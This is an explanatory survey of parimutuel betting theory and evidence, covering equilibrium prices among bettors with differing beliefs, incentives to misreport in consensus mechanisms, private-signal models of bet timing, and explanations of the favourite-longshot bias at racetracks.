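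A bettor's wealth also affects how much they gain from research. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, argues that wealthier traders have more reason to acquire information, and since their trades also carry more weight, a few of them can move the price towards the truth. In a proportional pool the argument holds only up to a point, because a bettor can win only what other bettors hold. If a bettor with share w of the wealth learns how a fair coin landed, while everybody else still puts the chance of heads at 0.5, the bettor's share rises by w(1 − w)/(1 + w). With 1 per cent of the wealth, the bettor gains about 1 per cent of the pool, nearly doubling their money. With 50 per cent the gain is 17 per cent of the pool, and with 90 per cent it is only about 5 per cent, since there is little left to win. The gain is largest at a share of about 41 per cent. A bettor who already dominates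 the pool therefore has little reason to pay for better information, even though the price depends almost entirely on what that bettor believes.

A proportional bettor can lose the whole return on an early bet if others copy it. Suppose that Ann stakes first and Ben, seeing her money, assumes she knows something and adopts her 0.8. Because they now have the same probabilities, their wealth grows at the same rate and none moves between them, whatever the outcome. If Ann is right, the price is more accurate than it would have been if Ben had kept to 0.4, but she has earned nothing by improving it. She would have done better to wait until Ben could no longer change his bet.

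## A pool whose bettors back the outcome with the best expected return

Bettors who only want to maximize their expected profit stake everything on the outcome with the best expected return. An outcome's expected return per unit staked is p ÷ price, where p is the probability the bettor gives it.

Unlike proportional bettors, these bettors can't ignore the closing prices, because their best bets depend on the prices, which depend on everybody's bets. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved in *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities: The Pari-Mutuel Method* (1959) that there is always exactly one set of prices at which all the bettors are content with their bets.

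### The equilibrium

In Eisenberg and Gale's model, each bettor has a fixed budget and fixed probabilities for the outcomes. Brown and Lin (2003), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, restate the three conditions for an equilibrium:

- Each bettor stakes the whole budget.
- The price of each outcome is the fraction of all the money that bettors have staked on it.
- Bettors stake money only on outcomes for which their own probability ÷ price is highest.

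If Ann bets her unit on the event and Ben bets his against it, the price of 0.5 is an equilibrium. At that price, Ann expects to get back 1.6 from a unit bet on the event and 0.4 from a unit bet against it. Ben expects 0.8 and 1.2 from the same two bets, so neither wants to switch.

The loser's whole stake moves to the winner, so after one round one of them has all the money and there is nobody left to bet against. With proportional betting, Ben would have lost only a third of his unit if the event happened. If the event's real chance is 0.7, Ben takes everything three times in ten despite being the worse forecaster. A bigger pool would last longer, but it would also need someone to give the losers fresh budgets.

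With more outcomes, the equilibrium is harder to guess. Patz and Picur (1975), in *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method*, work out the prices for three bettors with equal budgets and three horses:

| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bettor's probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | All on horse 2 |
| Second bettor's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | All on horse 1 |
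| Third bettor's probabilities | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Half on horse 1, half on horse 3 |
| Average probability | 0.617 | 0.275 | 0.108 | |
| Equilibrium price | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.167 | |

The first bettor thinks horses 1 and 2 are equally likely to win and backs the cheaper one. The third expects to get back 1.2 per unit from either horse 1 or horse 3, so is willing to split the money between them. The price of horse 1 is well below the average of the three bettors' probabilities for it and equals the lowest of them.

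### Why there is exactly one set of prices

Eisenberg and Gale's proof replaces the betting problem with a maximisation problem. Think of the pool as issuing tickets on each outcome, and suppose a planner divides the tickets among the bettors. If an outcome occurs, each bettor gets the same share of the pool as their share of the tickets on it. Let U be the share of the pool that a bettor expects to get, judged by their own probabilities, and measure budgets as fractions of all the money. The planner chooses the division that maximises

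sum over all bettors of (budget × ln U)

A best division exists because the supply of tickets is limited. The optimality conditions, which Agrawal, Megiddo and Armbruster (2009), in *Equilibrium in Prediction Markets with Buyers and Sellers*, write out, give the prices. Giving a bettor slightly more of the tickets on an outcome raises the sum at a rate of budget × p ÷ U, where p is that bettor's probability for the outcome. At the best division, this rate must be the same for everyone who holds tickets on the outcome, and no higher for anyone else, or else the planner could improve the sum by moving tickets. The common rate is the outcome's price. For every bettor and outcome, therefore,

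p ÷ price ≤ U ÷ budget

with equality if the bettor holds tickets on that outcome. The right-hand side is the same for all outcomes, so bettors hold tickets only where their ratio of probability to price is highest. The equality also implies that the tickets each bettor holds cost exactly their budget. All the equilibrium conditions are then satisfied.

The prices are unique because the logarithm curves downwards. If two best divisions gave some bettor different values of U, a division halfway between them would score higher than both, so neither would be the best. Every best division therefore gives each bettor the same U, and the price of an outcome is the highest value of budget × p ÷ U among the bettors. U is 0.8 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben, so the price of the event is 0.5, the larger of Ann's 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 and Ben's 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33. The bets need not be unique, since bettors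 who are indifferent between outcomes can sometimes swap tickets without changing the prices.

Solving the same programme gives the prices in an ordinary market where buyers with fixed budgets compete for fixed supplies of goods. Here the goods are tickets, and a buyer values each one at the probability that it pays. Computers can solve the programme quickly even when there are many bettors and outcomes. In 1975, Patz and Picur found the calculation laborious by hand for three bettors and three horses, so they wrote a simulation in which bettors staked their money over 1,000 small rounds. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the prices would be the same if people could sell bets as well as buy them, so a pool's ban on selling doesn't distort its prices.

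### How bettors could reach the equilibrium

Real bettors arrive at different times, see the current odds and place a bet, rather than solving a maximisation problem together. Norvig (1967), in *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, proved that a fixed group can reach the equilibrium prices through repeated bids. Brown and Lin proved a similar result for bettors who arrive one at a time from a large population and bet only once. Each stakes one unit on the horse with the highest ratio of the bettor's own probability to the current price. As the number of bettors grows, the prices converge with probability 1 to the Eisenberg-Gale equilibrium for the population.

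Suppose half the bettors think like Ann and half like Ben. While the price is between 0.4 and 0.8, Ann's half bets on the event and Ben's half bets against it, so the next bet is equally likely to go either way and the price drifts towards 0.5. If the early bets happen to push the price above 0.8, everybody bets against the event, and if they push it below 0.4, everybody bets on it.

The general proof uses the squared distance between current and equilibrium prices, dividing each outcome's term by its equilibrium price. The next bettor tends to avoid outcomes priced above equilibrium, so the distance shrinks on average. Each bet is also a smaller fraction of the pool than the one before, so random fluctuations die out.

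Although the prices converge, some bettors will regret their bets. Someone with Ben's opinion who arrives when the price is 0.3 will back the event, expecting a return of 1.33 per unit bet. If the pool closes at 0.5, that bet has an expected return of 0.8. In Brown and Lin's model, bettors treat the current price as final, don't learn from it and can't delay their bets. Early bettors run the biggest risk of betting on the wrong side and get nothing in return for it.

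### What the price reveals

Proportional betting makes the price an average of beliefs, but here the price depends mainly on how much money is on each side. For two outcomes and n bettors with equal stakes, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, prove that

price = median of the n beliefs and the fractions 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n

For Ann and Ben, the price is the median of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if Ann became certain that the event would happen or if Ben became certain that it wouldn't.

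Unequal budgets can make the price even less informative. Suppose Dan has 80 units and thinks the event has a probability of 0.6, while Ben has 20 units and thinks it has a probability of 0.4. At any price below 0.6, Dan would stake all 80 on the event, which would push the price to at least 0.8. At any price above 0.6, he would stake all 80 against it, which would push the price to 0.2 or lower. The only possible equilibrium price is 0.6, where Dan expects the same return from either side. He stakes 60 on the event and 20 against it, and Ben stakes 20 against it.

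The argument doesn't depend on Ben's belief. If Ben had secretly seen that the event had not happened, the price would still be 0.6, whereas proportional betting would have lowered it from 0.56 to 0.48. Ben would still profit, since his 20 units would return 50. So the pool can pay generously for information that has no effect on its forecast. Freeman and Pennock report that Eisenberg and Gale themselves thought it undesirable that the equilibrium could ignore some bettors.

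Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, compare both kinds of betting in a group of five. Each member gets an independent signal about which of two outcomes is true, and the signals are right with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The first and last signals favour outcome A and the others favour B, so the members' probabilities for A are 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. If the members stake everything on the side with the higher expected return, the price of A is 0.4. If they use Kelly betting, the price is the average of their probabilities, 0.52. Combining the five signals by Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.72, so both prices are too low, but the Kelly price at least favours the more probable outcome.

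With equal stakes, betting for expected return produces the same favourite as a simple majority vote. In a large group, that favourite is almost certain to be the true outcome if everyone has an independent signal that is better than a coin toss and the signals' accuracy doesn't fade towards chance as the group grows. But an observer can't tell from the price how confident the bettors were.

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out how much an observer can infer. Manski assumes a very large population of bettors whose budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. In equilibrium,

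price = fraction of bettors whose belief is higher than the price

The economist Mukhtar Ali had published the same condition for two-horse races in 1977. If the price is P, the average belief can be anywhere between P² and 2P − P². The average is lowest when the fraction P who back the event think its probability is only slightly above P, and the rest think it is 0. It is highest when the backers are certain of the event and the rest think its probability is only slightly below P. So at a price of 0.5, the average belief can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. A price of 0.9 is more informative, since the average must then be between 0.81 and 0.99.

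If budgets and beliefs are related, for instance because richer bettors are more optimistic, the condition applies to units of money instead of people. Manski also shows that the price needn't change when people learn from it. If Ann sees a price of 0.5 and lowers her belief from 0.8 to 0.6, she still bets everything on the event. As long as nobody's belief crosses the price, the bets and the price stay the same.

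Manski's result challenged the common practice of reading market prices as probabilities. In reply, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gave conditions under which the price equals the average belief, and found that the two are usually close across a broad class of models. Manski accepts in his final version that the price is the budget-weighted average if everybody maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, as proportional bettors do. The disagreement is therefore about how real people bet. Similarly, according to *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015), prices behave like weighted averages when people limit their bets because they dislike risk, but can behave erratically when people bet until their money runs out.

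Brown and Lin calculated how far prices would be from average beliefs for several plausible distributions of beliefs. In one four-horse race, bettors on average gave each of two favourites a probability of 0.38 and each of two outsiders 0.12, while the equilibrium prices were 0.35 and 0.15. Prices were closer together than average beliefs in most of their examples, which might help explain the favourite-longshot bias.

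### A proxy for each bettor

An operator could collect probabilities and compute the equilibrium directly. Freeman and Pennock study this design, which they call the *parimutuel consensus mechanism*. Each person reports a probability and a maximum stake to a software proxy. As the odds change, the proxy moves the money to the outcome with the highest expected return under the reported probability, until no proxy can improve that return by switching. Bettors don't have to watch the odds or guess where they will close, and those who report early aren't stuck with an outcome whose odds later get worse.

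For a yes-or-no question, the mechanism finds a single price. People who reported more than the price stake everything on yes, and people who reported less stake everything on no. People who reported exactly the price stake only what is needed to balance the two sides, and keep the rest. In one of Freeman and Pennock's examples, the reports and maximum stakes lead to these bets:

| Report | Maximum stake | Bet |
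|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 on no |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 on no |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 on no, 1 kept |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 on yes |

There are 6 units on yes and 4 on no, so the price is 0.6. The mechanism has six properties:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Individual rationality | Nobody who reports honestly expects to lose money |
| Budget balance | Payments to bettors sum to zero |
| Pareto optimality | No further side bet could make one person better off without making another worse off |
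| Anonymity | Payments depend on reports and stakes, and not on who made them |
| Sybil-proofness | Nobody gains by splitting into several identities or by merging with people who made the same report |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody would prefer another person's bet that they could have afforded |

Freeman and Pennock prove that, under a mild condition on the reports, no other wagering mechanism has all six. Their proof first shows that every ticket that pays 1 if the answer is yes must have the same price. Suppose a mechanism charged Ann more per ticket than another buyer. Both could split into many small identities, all spending the same amount. Sybil-proofness and anonymity imply that splitting wouldn't change what they paid per ticket, so each of Ann's identities would get fewer tickets for the same money and would envy the other buyer's identities. Envy-freeness rules this out. By the same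 argument, all no tickets must have the same price.

Budget balance requires the mechanism to sell equal numbers of yes and no tickets. Exactly one ticket in each pair pays 1, so the two prices must sum to 1. Individual rationality ensures that nobody pays more for a ticket than they think it is worth.

The mechanism must also make everyone whose report differs from the price stake their full amount. If one yes buyer held money back, Pareto optimality would require everyone whose report differs from that buyer's to stake everything. Another yes buyer would then have spent more on tickets that the first buyer also considers underpriced, so the first buyer would envy them. Once everyone stakes in full, only the Eisenberg-Gale price balances the two sides.

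The extra condition guarantees that there is another buyer to envy. It requires at least four different reports, and it requires that neither the people with the lowest report nor those with the highest have enough money to balance the rest of the pool by themselves. Dan and Ben's pool does not meet the condition, but it held more than 99.97 per cent of the time in pools that Freeman and Pennock generated from real forecasts and very unequal stakes.

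### When lying pays

Truthfulness can't be added to the list, because no mechanism that satisfies the first three properties is also truthful. Freeman and Pennock give an example in which three people stake 1 unit each and believe the probability of yes is 0.4, 2/3 and 0.8. If all three report honestly, the price is 2/3, which equals the second person's belief, so that person expects no profit. If the second person reports 0.6 instead, the price falls to 0.6, and the mechanism stakes half a unit of their money on yes, which buys 5/6 of a ticket. By their real belief, this is worth 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/9, so they expect to gain 5/9 − 1/2 = 1/18.

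Judged by the second person's belief, the lie costs the first person 1/6 of a unit because it makes their "no" tickets more expensive. The liar gets only a third of that. The rest goes to the third person, who reported honestly and can now buy "yes" tickets more cheaply.

The false report and the new price are both 0.6, and Freeman and Pennock prove that a profitable lie must always match the new price exactly. Suppose someone thinks yes is at least as likely as the price implies, and wants to make yes tickets cheaper. They have to report a number below the honest price. There are three possibilities:

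- If the report is above the new price, the proxy still stakes everything on yes. An honest report would also be above that price, so all the bets would balance there with an honest report too. As there is only one equilibrium, the price can't have changed.
- If the report is below the new price, the proxy stakes everything on no, which the liar believes is the wrong side.
- If the report equals the new price, the proxy can buy yes tickets at the lower price, and only then can the lie make a profit.

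The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone who wants cheaper no tickets.

Lying can be very profitable in tiny pools. If both report honestly, Ann expects a profit of 0.6 and Ben expects 0.2. If Ben reports 0.79 while Ann is honest, the price rises to 0.79. His proxy then needs to stake only about 0.27 against the event to balance Ann's unit, and his expected profit rises to 0.49. If Ann reports 0.41 while Ben is honest, her expected profit rises only to 0.66.

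If they both tell these lies, the price returns to 0.5, but Ann's proxy bets against the event and Ben's bets on it. Ann then expects to lose 0.6 and Ben 0.2, each by their own beliefs. Each needs to know what the other will report in order to lie safely.

The incentives are different for people who care about the forecast instead of the money. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) shows that with two outcomes, someone who only wants the price close to their own belief can't gain by lying. If the price is 0.5 and Ann wants it nearer to 0.8, raising her report has no effect, because the price is a median and doesn't depend on how far above it her report is. With three or more outcomes, people like Ann can sometimes gain by lying.

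Averaging people's reports would not remove the incentive to lie. Chambers and colleagues consider a group that invests shared wealth according to the average of its members' reported probabilities. Every member wants to maximise the expected logarithm of that wealth. If Ann and Ben are the members, Ann reports 1 and Ben reports 0, each to pull the average towards their own belief. The average is 0.5, the same as the pool price. For any number of people and outcomes, each person's equilibrium report matches the fractions of their budget they would stake on each outcome in an Eisenberg-Gale pool with equal budgets.

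### How often a bettor could gain by lying

Each bettor has less influence on the price as the number of bettors grows. Freeman and Pennock prove that honest reporting becomes the best strategy as that number approaches infinity, on average over what the others might report. They also measured how often a bettor would gain by lying in pools of realistic size, using forecasts from the ProbabilitySports contest for 1,643 American football matches between 2000 and 2004. Each match had between 64 and 1,574 forecasters.

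The contestants had given probabilities but staked no money, so Freeman and Pennock generated stakes for them. In the most unequal version, the stakes followed a distribution in which roughly 20 per cent of people have 80 per cent of the wealth. For each match, they picked 50 people at random, treated each person's original forecast as their real belief, and tried every report from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

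When everyone staked the same amount, nobody could have gained by lying. When stakes were very unequal, 55 of the 82,150 people (0.07 per cent) could have gained, and they had staked, on average, 119 times as much as the average bettor. Their best lies would have earned them only 1 to 2 per cent of their stakes, and differed from their real beliefs by about 0.04.

A larger share of people can gain by lying when the pool is small. Freeman and Pennock drew random groups from the same forecasts and found that about 10 per cent of people could gain this way in groups of ten, compared with under 2 per cent in groups of fifty. The figures were similar whether stakes were equal or unequal.

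In some ways the test exaggerates the temptation to lie, because the liar knows all the other reports. A real bettor would have to guess them, and a bad guess could put the whole stake on the wrong side. But the test considers only one liar at a time, and it could miss small gains from reports between whole percentages.

The test also assumes that beliefs are fixed and that everyone reports once. So it can't show whether people would delay or disguise their reports to stop others from copying them, which a proxy does nothing to prevent.

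The pool also gives bettors little reason to refine their forecasts. When the price is 0.5, Ann makes the same bet whether she puts the outcome's probability at 0.6 or 0.95, and gets the same payout if she wins. Research that can't move her belief below 0.5 is worth nothing to her, however much it improves her forecast. A proportional bettor, by contrast, could use even a small improvement, because any change in her belief changes how she divides her money.

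## A racetrack pool with privately informed bettors

The Eisenberg-Gale equilibrium assumes that bettors don't change their opinions in response to other people's bets. At a racetrack, heavy betting on a horse may mean that somebody knows something about it, so bettors would like to see everyone else's bets before placing their own. They can't, because so much of the money arrives in the final minutes.

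In *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions* (2010), the economists Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the favourite-longshot bias can arise even when bettors reason correctly from everything they know. The odds on likely winners are then more generous than their chances justify.

### Betting on a private signal

The model has four steps:

1. Every bettor starts with the same probabilities for the horses.
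2. Each bettor receives a private signal, such as a tip from a stable, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. Without seeing any other bets, each bettor stakes one unit on one horse or stays out.
4. The pool pays out in the usual way, after takeout.

Bettors want expected profit, but they also get a fixed amount of enjoyment from having a bet. Without the enjoyment nobody would bet. People who start with the same probabilities and want only money should refuse to bet against each other, because anyone willing to take the other side probably has a better signal. (Economists call this the no-trade theorem.)

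Suppose that Comet is racing only Dingo, and that everyone enjoys betting enough to take part. Each bettor then follows a cutoff rule, backing Comet if their probability for it is above the cutoff and Dingo if it is below. In a large pool, someone exactly at the cutoff expects the same return from either horse:

probability of Comet ÷ share of bettors who back Comet when it is going to win = probability of Dingo ÷ share of bettors who back Dingo when it is going to win

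If the horses start out equally likely and the signals are symmetric, the cutoff is 0.5, and people back the horse they think will win. The cutoff moves when one horse is a known favourite. *Noise, Information and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2005) derives the cutoff for an example in which some signals are much stronger than others. If Comet starts with a probability of 0.7, the formula gives a cutoff of about 0.58 in a large pool, so someone who gives Comet a probability of 0.55 backs Dingo.

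This bettor allows for what the others will know. If Comet is going to win, most bettors will have had encouraging signals about it, so about 86 per cent will back it and a winning unit will pay only 1.16. If Dingo is going to win, 61 per cent will back Dingo and a winning unit will pay 1.64. With a 0.55 probability that Comet wins, the bettor expects to get back 0.64 from a unit on Comet and 0.74 from a unit on Dingo, so the enjoyment of betting has to make up for the loss.

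### A pool of two, three or four bettors

*Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) gives a smaller example. Comet and Dingo are equally likely to win, there is no takeout, and each bettor's signal independently points to the winner two times in three. Each bettor backs the horse their signal favours.

A bet on Comet is twice as likely if Comet is going to win as if Dingo is. A bet on Dingo is equally strong evidence the other way, so the two cancel out. Each bet by which Comet leads therefore doubles the odds in its favour. If it leads by two bets, the odds are 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. The same calculation works for a pool of any size:

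| Bettors | Bets on Comet | Bets on Dingo | Price of Comet | Comet's chance, given the bets | Expected return per unit on Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 30 | 18 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.64 |

If there are only two bettors and both back Comet, its price goes to 1, even though they could easily both be wrong. This is a *reverse* favourite-longshot bias, because the favourite is too expensive. With three bettors split 2–1, the price is exactly right. With four bettors split 3–1, Comet is slightly too cheap and Dingo is too expensive, with a price of 0.25 and a 0.2 chance of winning.

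With 30 bettors, Comet's lead of six bets makes it 64 times as likely to win as Dingo, but its price is only 0.6. The price depends on the proportion of bets on each horse, whereas the strength of the evidence depends on how many more bets one horse has than the other. A proportional pool, whose price averages beliefs, has a similar weakness.

For two equally likely horses, the 2010 paper gives a general condition. If P is the price of the less popular horse, the pool shows the favourite-longshot bias when

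ln((1 − P)/P) ÷ (1 − 2P) < number of bettors × ln(chance that a signal is right ÷ chance that it is wrong)

At a price of 1/3, the left side is 2.08. Signals that are right two-thirds of the time contribute ln 2 = 0.69 per bettor, so the two sides are equal with three bettors, as in the table. If signals were right only 55 per cent of the time, each bettor would contribute 0.20, and the bias would require more than ten bettors.

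The reverse bias in the smallest pool also depends on the rule that each bettor must back a single horse. If the two bettors could split their units, each would put about 0.68 of a unit on the horse their signal favoured, by my calculation from the paper's formula for expected payoffs. When their signals agreed, the favourite would hold about 0.68 of the pool but still have a 0.8 chance of winning, so it would be underbet.

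Lotteries are an extreme case of noise because nobody has information about which numbers will come up. A popular combination is no more likely to win than any other, but its backers share the jackpot with more people. A combination with twice the average number of tickets has half the average expected return. Ottaviani and Sørensen see it as an advantage of their theory that the same mechanism explains both the bias at racetracks and the reverse bias in lotteries.

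### What the closing odds reveal too late

As the number of bettors grows, the price of Comet settles near 2/3 if Comet is going to win and near 1/3 if Dingo is. Anyone who understood the model could then identify the winner with near certainty from the closing odds. The bettors can make this inference too, but only after the pool has closed. If they could keep revising their bets in response to the final odds, the bias would disappear.

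Real races are less predictable because all bettors share some uncertainty, such as how the ground will suit the horses. Suppose all the signals together identify the winner only nine times in ten. A favourite at a price of 2/3 would then win 90 per cent of the time instead of almost always, so the bias would be smaller, but the price would still be far too low.

When everyone's signals are equally accurate, nobody in a large pool gains on average. Each unit bet wins two times in three and pays 1.50, for an expected return of 1.00. Money moves from people with wrong signals to people with right ones, and the roles may be reversed next time. Someone who bets without a signal gets back only 0.75 on average, so someone who will bet anyway would pay up to a quarter of their stake for a signal, even though signals add nothing to the pool.

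If some signals are stronger than others, bettors with weak signals lose money to bettors with strong ones. In the 2005 example with equally likely horses, 75 per cent of bettors in a large pool back the winner, so each unit bet on the winner returns 1.33. Someone who is certain of the winner expects to get back 1.33 per unit, someone who is 75 per cent sure expects to break even, and someone with no information expects 0.67.

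Takeout drives out the people with weak signals first. Suppose the enjoyment of betting is worth 0.2 per unit staked. Without takeout, people bet if they are at least 67 per cent sure of a horse, and about two thirds of them take part. With a takeout of 16 per cent, they must be 91 per cent sure, and only 18 per cent take part. The pool then contains less information overall, but each remaining bet is much stronger evidence, so the price understates that evidence by more. The theory therefore predicts a larger favourite-longshot bias where takeout is higher, other things being equal.

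### When to place a bet

The model assumes that everyone bets at the last moment. In *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) ask whether bettors would choose to.

Suppose Ann's signal raises her estimate of Comet's chance of winning to 2/3 while its price in a large pool is 0.5. If the price stays there, she expects a return of 1.33 per unit bet. If she bets early and others infer what she knows, their money may push the price to 2/3, which would reduce her expected return to 1.00. On a stock exchange she could have bought at the old price and profited from the rise, but a pool pays early and late bets at the same final odds, so she gains nothing by being first. By waiting, she hides her signal and may learn from other people's bets.

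In the model, bettors who are too small to affect the odds all wait until the final period and bet simultaneously. The odds reflect their information only at the close, which is too late for an operator who wants an early forecast, and none of these bettors can use what the others know.

Large bettors who share the same information have the opposite incentive. They have no secret to protect, but each wants to take the profitable bets before the others do. Suppose casual bettors have put 50 on Comet and 50 on Dingo, there is no takeout, and two large bettors both know that Comet has a 0.8 chance of winning. The best stakes are:

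| Order of betting | First bettor's stake | Second bettor's stake | First bettor's expected profit | Second bettor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 43 | 43 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One after the other | 57 | 39 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The first bettor's larger stake worsens the odds, so the second bettor bets less. Two companies face the same strategic problem when they choose how much of a product to make, knowing that total output will determine its price. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that if each bettor can bet only once, either all of them bet in the first period or all but one do.

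Comet remains underpriced even after the large bets, because each bettor stops early to protect the return on money already staked. Its price is 0.73 if they bet simultaneously and 0.75 if one goes first. A betting syndicate with a large bankroll and private information would face both incentives at once, but the paper analyses them only separately.

The two incentives together could explain why people bet substantial amounts both early and late. In one dataset the paper cites, about half the money arrived in the last three minutes. The paper also cites a 1982 study by Asch, Malkiel and Quandt, who found that late bets contained more information about the finishing order than early ones.

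### Camerer's cancelled bets

If bettors copy what looks like informed money, someone could mislead them with a large bet. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested this by placing bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelling them. He compared each horse he bet on with another that had similar odds before the bet.

The bets visibly moved the odds. They tended slightly to attract other money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Camerer suggests that some people took the bets as information and others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. An earlier version of the paper (Camerer 1996) concluded more simply that bettors did not mistakenly infer information from the bets, which is also consistent with an average effect near zero.

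The experiment suggests that a large early bet doesn't necessarily attract enough imitators to ruin its own odds, which weakens one of Ann's reasons to wait. She still has her other reason, the chance to learn from other people's bets.

Unlike Camerer, a manipulator usually couldn't withdraw the money. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that, partly to prevent manipulation, racing rules typically forbid people to cancel a bet after leaving the window unless they can prove a mistake. Someone who backed Dingo to lengthen Comet's odds would have to leave that money on Dingo.

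### The size of the bias

The psychologist Richard Griffith documented the favourite-longshot bias in 1949 by grouping horses with similar closing odds and counting how often they won. According to Whelan, the prices were highly correlated with the winning rates, but favourites won more often than their prices implied.

*Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) used data on all 6.4 million horse starts (one horse running in one race) in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting on the favourite in every race would have lost 5.5 per cent of the money staked, and betting on horses at random would have lost 23 per cent. Bets on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer, which pay a profit of at least 100 per unit staked, lost about 61 per cent. The bias was large, but backing favourites was still unprofitable after takeout.

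They found similar patterns in 2.7 million starts in Australia and 380,000 in Britain, where bookmakers set some or all of the odds. They cite two exceptions, studies that found no bias in a total of 5,343 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan.

### Rival explanations

Several theories can produce the same pattern in bets on the winner, but they differ in what else they predict:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
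|---|---|
| Bettors have private signals and can't see the final odds | The bias grows with the number of informed bettors and reverses when bets are mostly noise |
| Bettors love risk | Any two bets with the same odds have the same expected return, however complicated the bets are |
| Bettors overestimate small probabilities | A bet on a combination of results reflects the errors people make about each part |
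| Bettors trust misleading forecasts from the track | The bias is larger at tracks with worse forecasts |

Others attribute the bias to limits on what informed bettors can do to correct the price. If Comet has a 0.8 chance of winning and takeout is 16 per cent, even perfectly informed bettors stop backing it at a price of 0.672, because above that they would expect to lose money. Differences in fixed beliefs can also produce the bias, as in Brown and Lin's examples.

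#### Love of risk or errors about probability

Suppose bets on horses at 100/1 return 39 cents per dollar on average, so the horses win about once in 259 races. Takeout aside, bettors might know the true chance but value a $100 profit enough to bet anyway. Or they might care only about expected profit but bet as if the horses won once in 101 races. Data on single winners can't separate these explanations, because some taste for risk or some error about probabilities can fit any set of odds.

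Snowberg and Wolfers therefore looked at bets on combinations. An *exacta* is a bet on the first two horses in order, a *quinella* on the first two in either order, and a *trifecta* on the first three in order. They fitted both theories to bets on the winner, then used each to predict the prices of the combinations.

Suppose a horse at 4/1 wins and one at 9/1 comes second. The exacta on that result paid 39/1 on average. A bettor as risk-loving as bets on the winner suggest would accept 39/1 even if the exacta won only once in 54 times, because such a bettor likes long odds for their own sake. Under the other theory, bettors price the exacta from its two parts. They judge horses at 4/1 and 9/1 about equally well, so the theory predicts no extra penalty for combining them.

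Overestimating small probabilities fitted the prices of all three combinations better:

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misjudged probabilities | How often misjudged probabilities came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

Another test used exacta and quinella odds to predict which of the first two finishers had won. Across 60,288 races, predictions that assumed bettors misjudge probabilities were positively correlated with the results, while those that assumed bettors love risk were negatively correlated.

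These results are strong evidence against a simple love of risk, although the better theory's predictions still had large errors. The results also depend on the assumption that bettors misjudge each part of a combination and multiply those errors. If bettors instead misjudge the probability of the whole combination, the two theories make identical predictions.

The results also don't rule out private information as an explanation for the bias. Snowberg and Wolfers list Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory among those that could make bettors act as if they had misjudged the probabilities. A more direct test of the theory is whether the bias shrinks when there are many outcomes and few bettors. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies that found a smaller or reversed bias in exactas and similar bets, and in races with fewer bettors, but more recent data are less favourable to the theory.

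#### Misleading forecasts from the track

Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019), in *Parallax and Tax*, collected data on 238,297 starts in 30,631 races at 30 North American tracks between 2016 and 2018. On average, bets at 1/1 lost 15 per cent, bets at 20/1 lost 29 per cent and bets at 50/1 lost 47 per cent. They also found a severe bias in exactas. Exacta bets on two horses picked at random lost 33 per cent, compared with an average takeout of 21 per cent. This bias is hard to reconcile with the prediction that noise should shrink the bias in such bets.

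The bias also varied greatly between tracks. At some, favourites and longshots had about the same expected return, while at others someone who picked horses at random would have lost up to twice the takeout. Love of risk or errors about probability could explain this only if they also differed greatly from track to track. Private information could explain it if tracks differed in how many informed bettors they attracted, but Green and colleagues propose another cause.

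Before betting opens, a track employee publishes *morning-line odds*, a forecast of each horse's closing odds. They don't affect payouts, but they appear in the printed programme and on the odds board. The forecasts are not extreme enough. They rarely go beyond 30/1, and horses forecast at 30/1 closed at more than 50/1 on average. Odds of 30/1 imply about a 3 per cent chance of winning, but only 83 of the 7,869 horses with that forecast won, or 1.1 per cent. Horses forecast at 1/1 had an implied chance of about 40 per cent but won 56 per cent of the time.

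Tracks with less accurate forecasts had a larger favourite-longshot bias. The correlation between the size of a track's forecasting errors and the average return from random bets there was −0.63. Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand, where tracks publish ratings instead of forecast odds, show no such bias.

In the model that Green and colleagues use to explain these facts, gullible people bet first and believe the track's forecast. Well-informed people bet later and receive a *rebate*, a refund of part of the takeout. Suppose a favourite has a 0.6 chance of winning, the track forecasts 0.5, and takeout is 20 per cent. The gullible bettors split their money evenly, so a dollar bet on the favourite returns 96 cents on average and a dollar bet on the longshot returns 64 cents.

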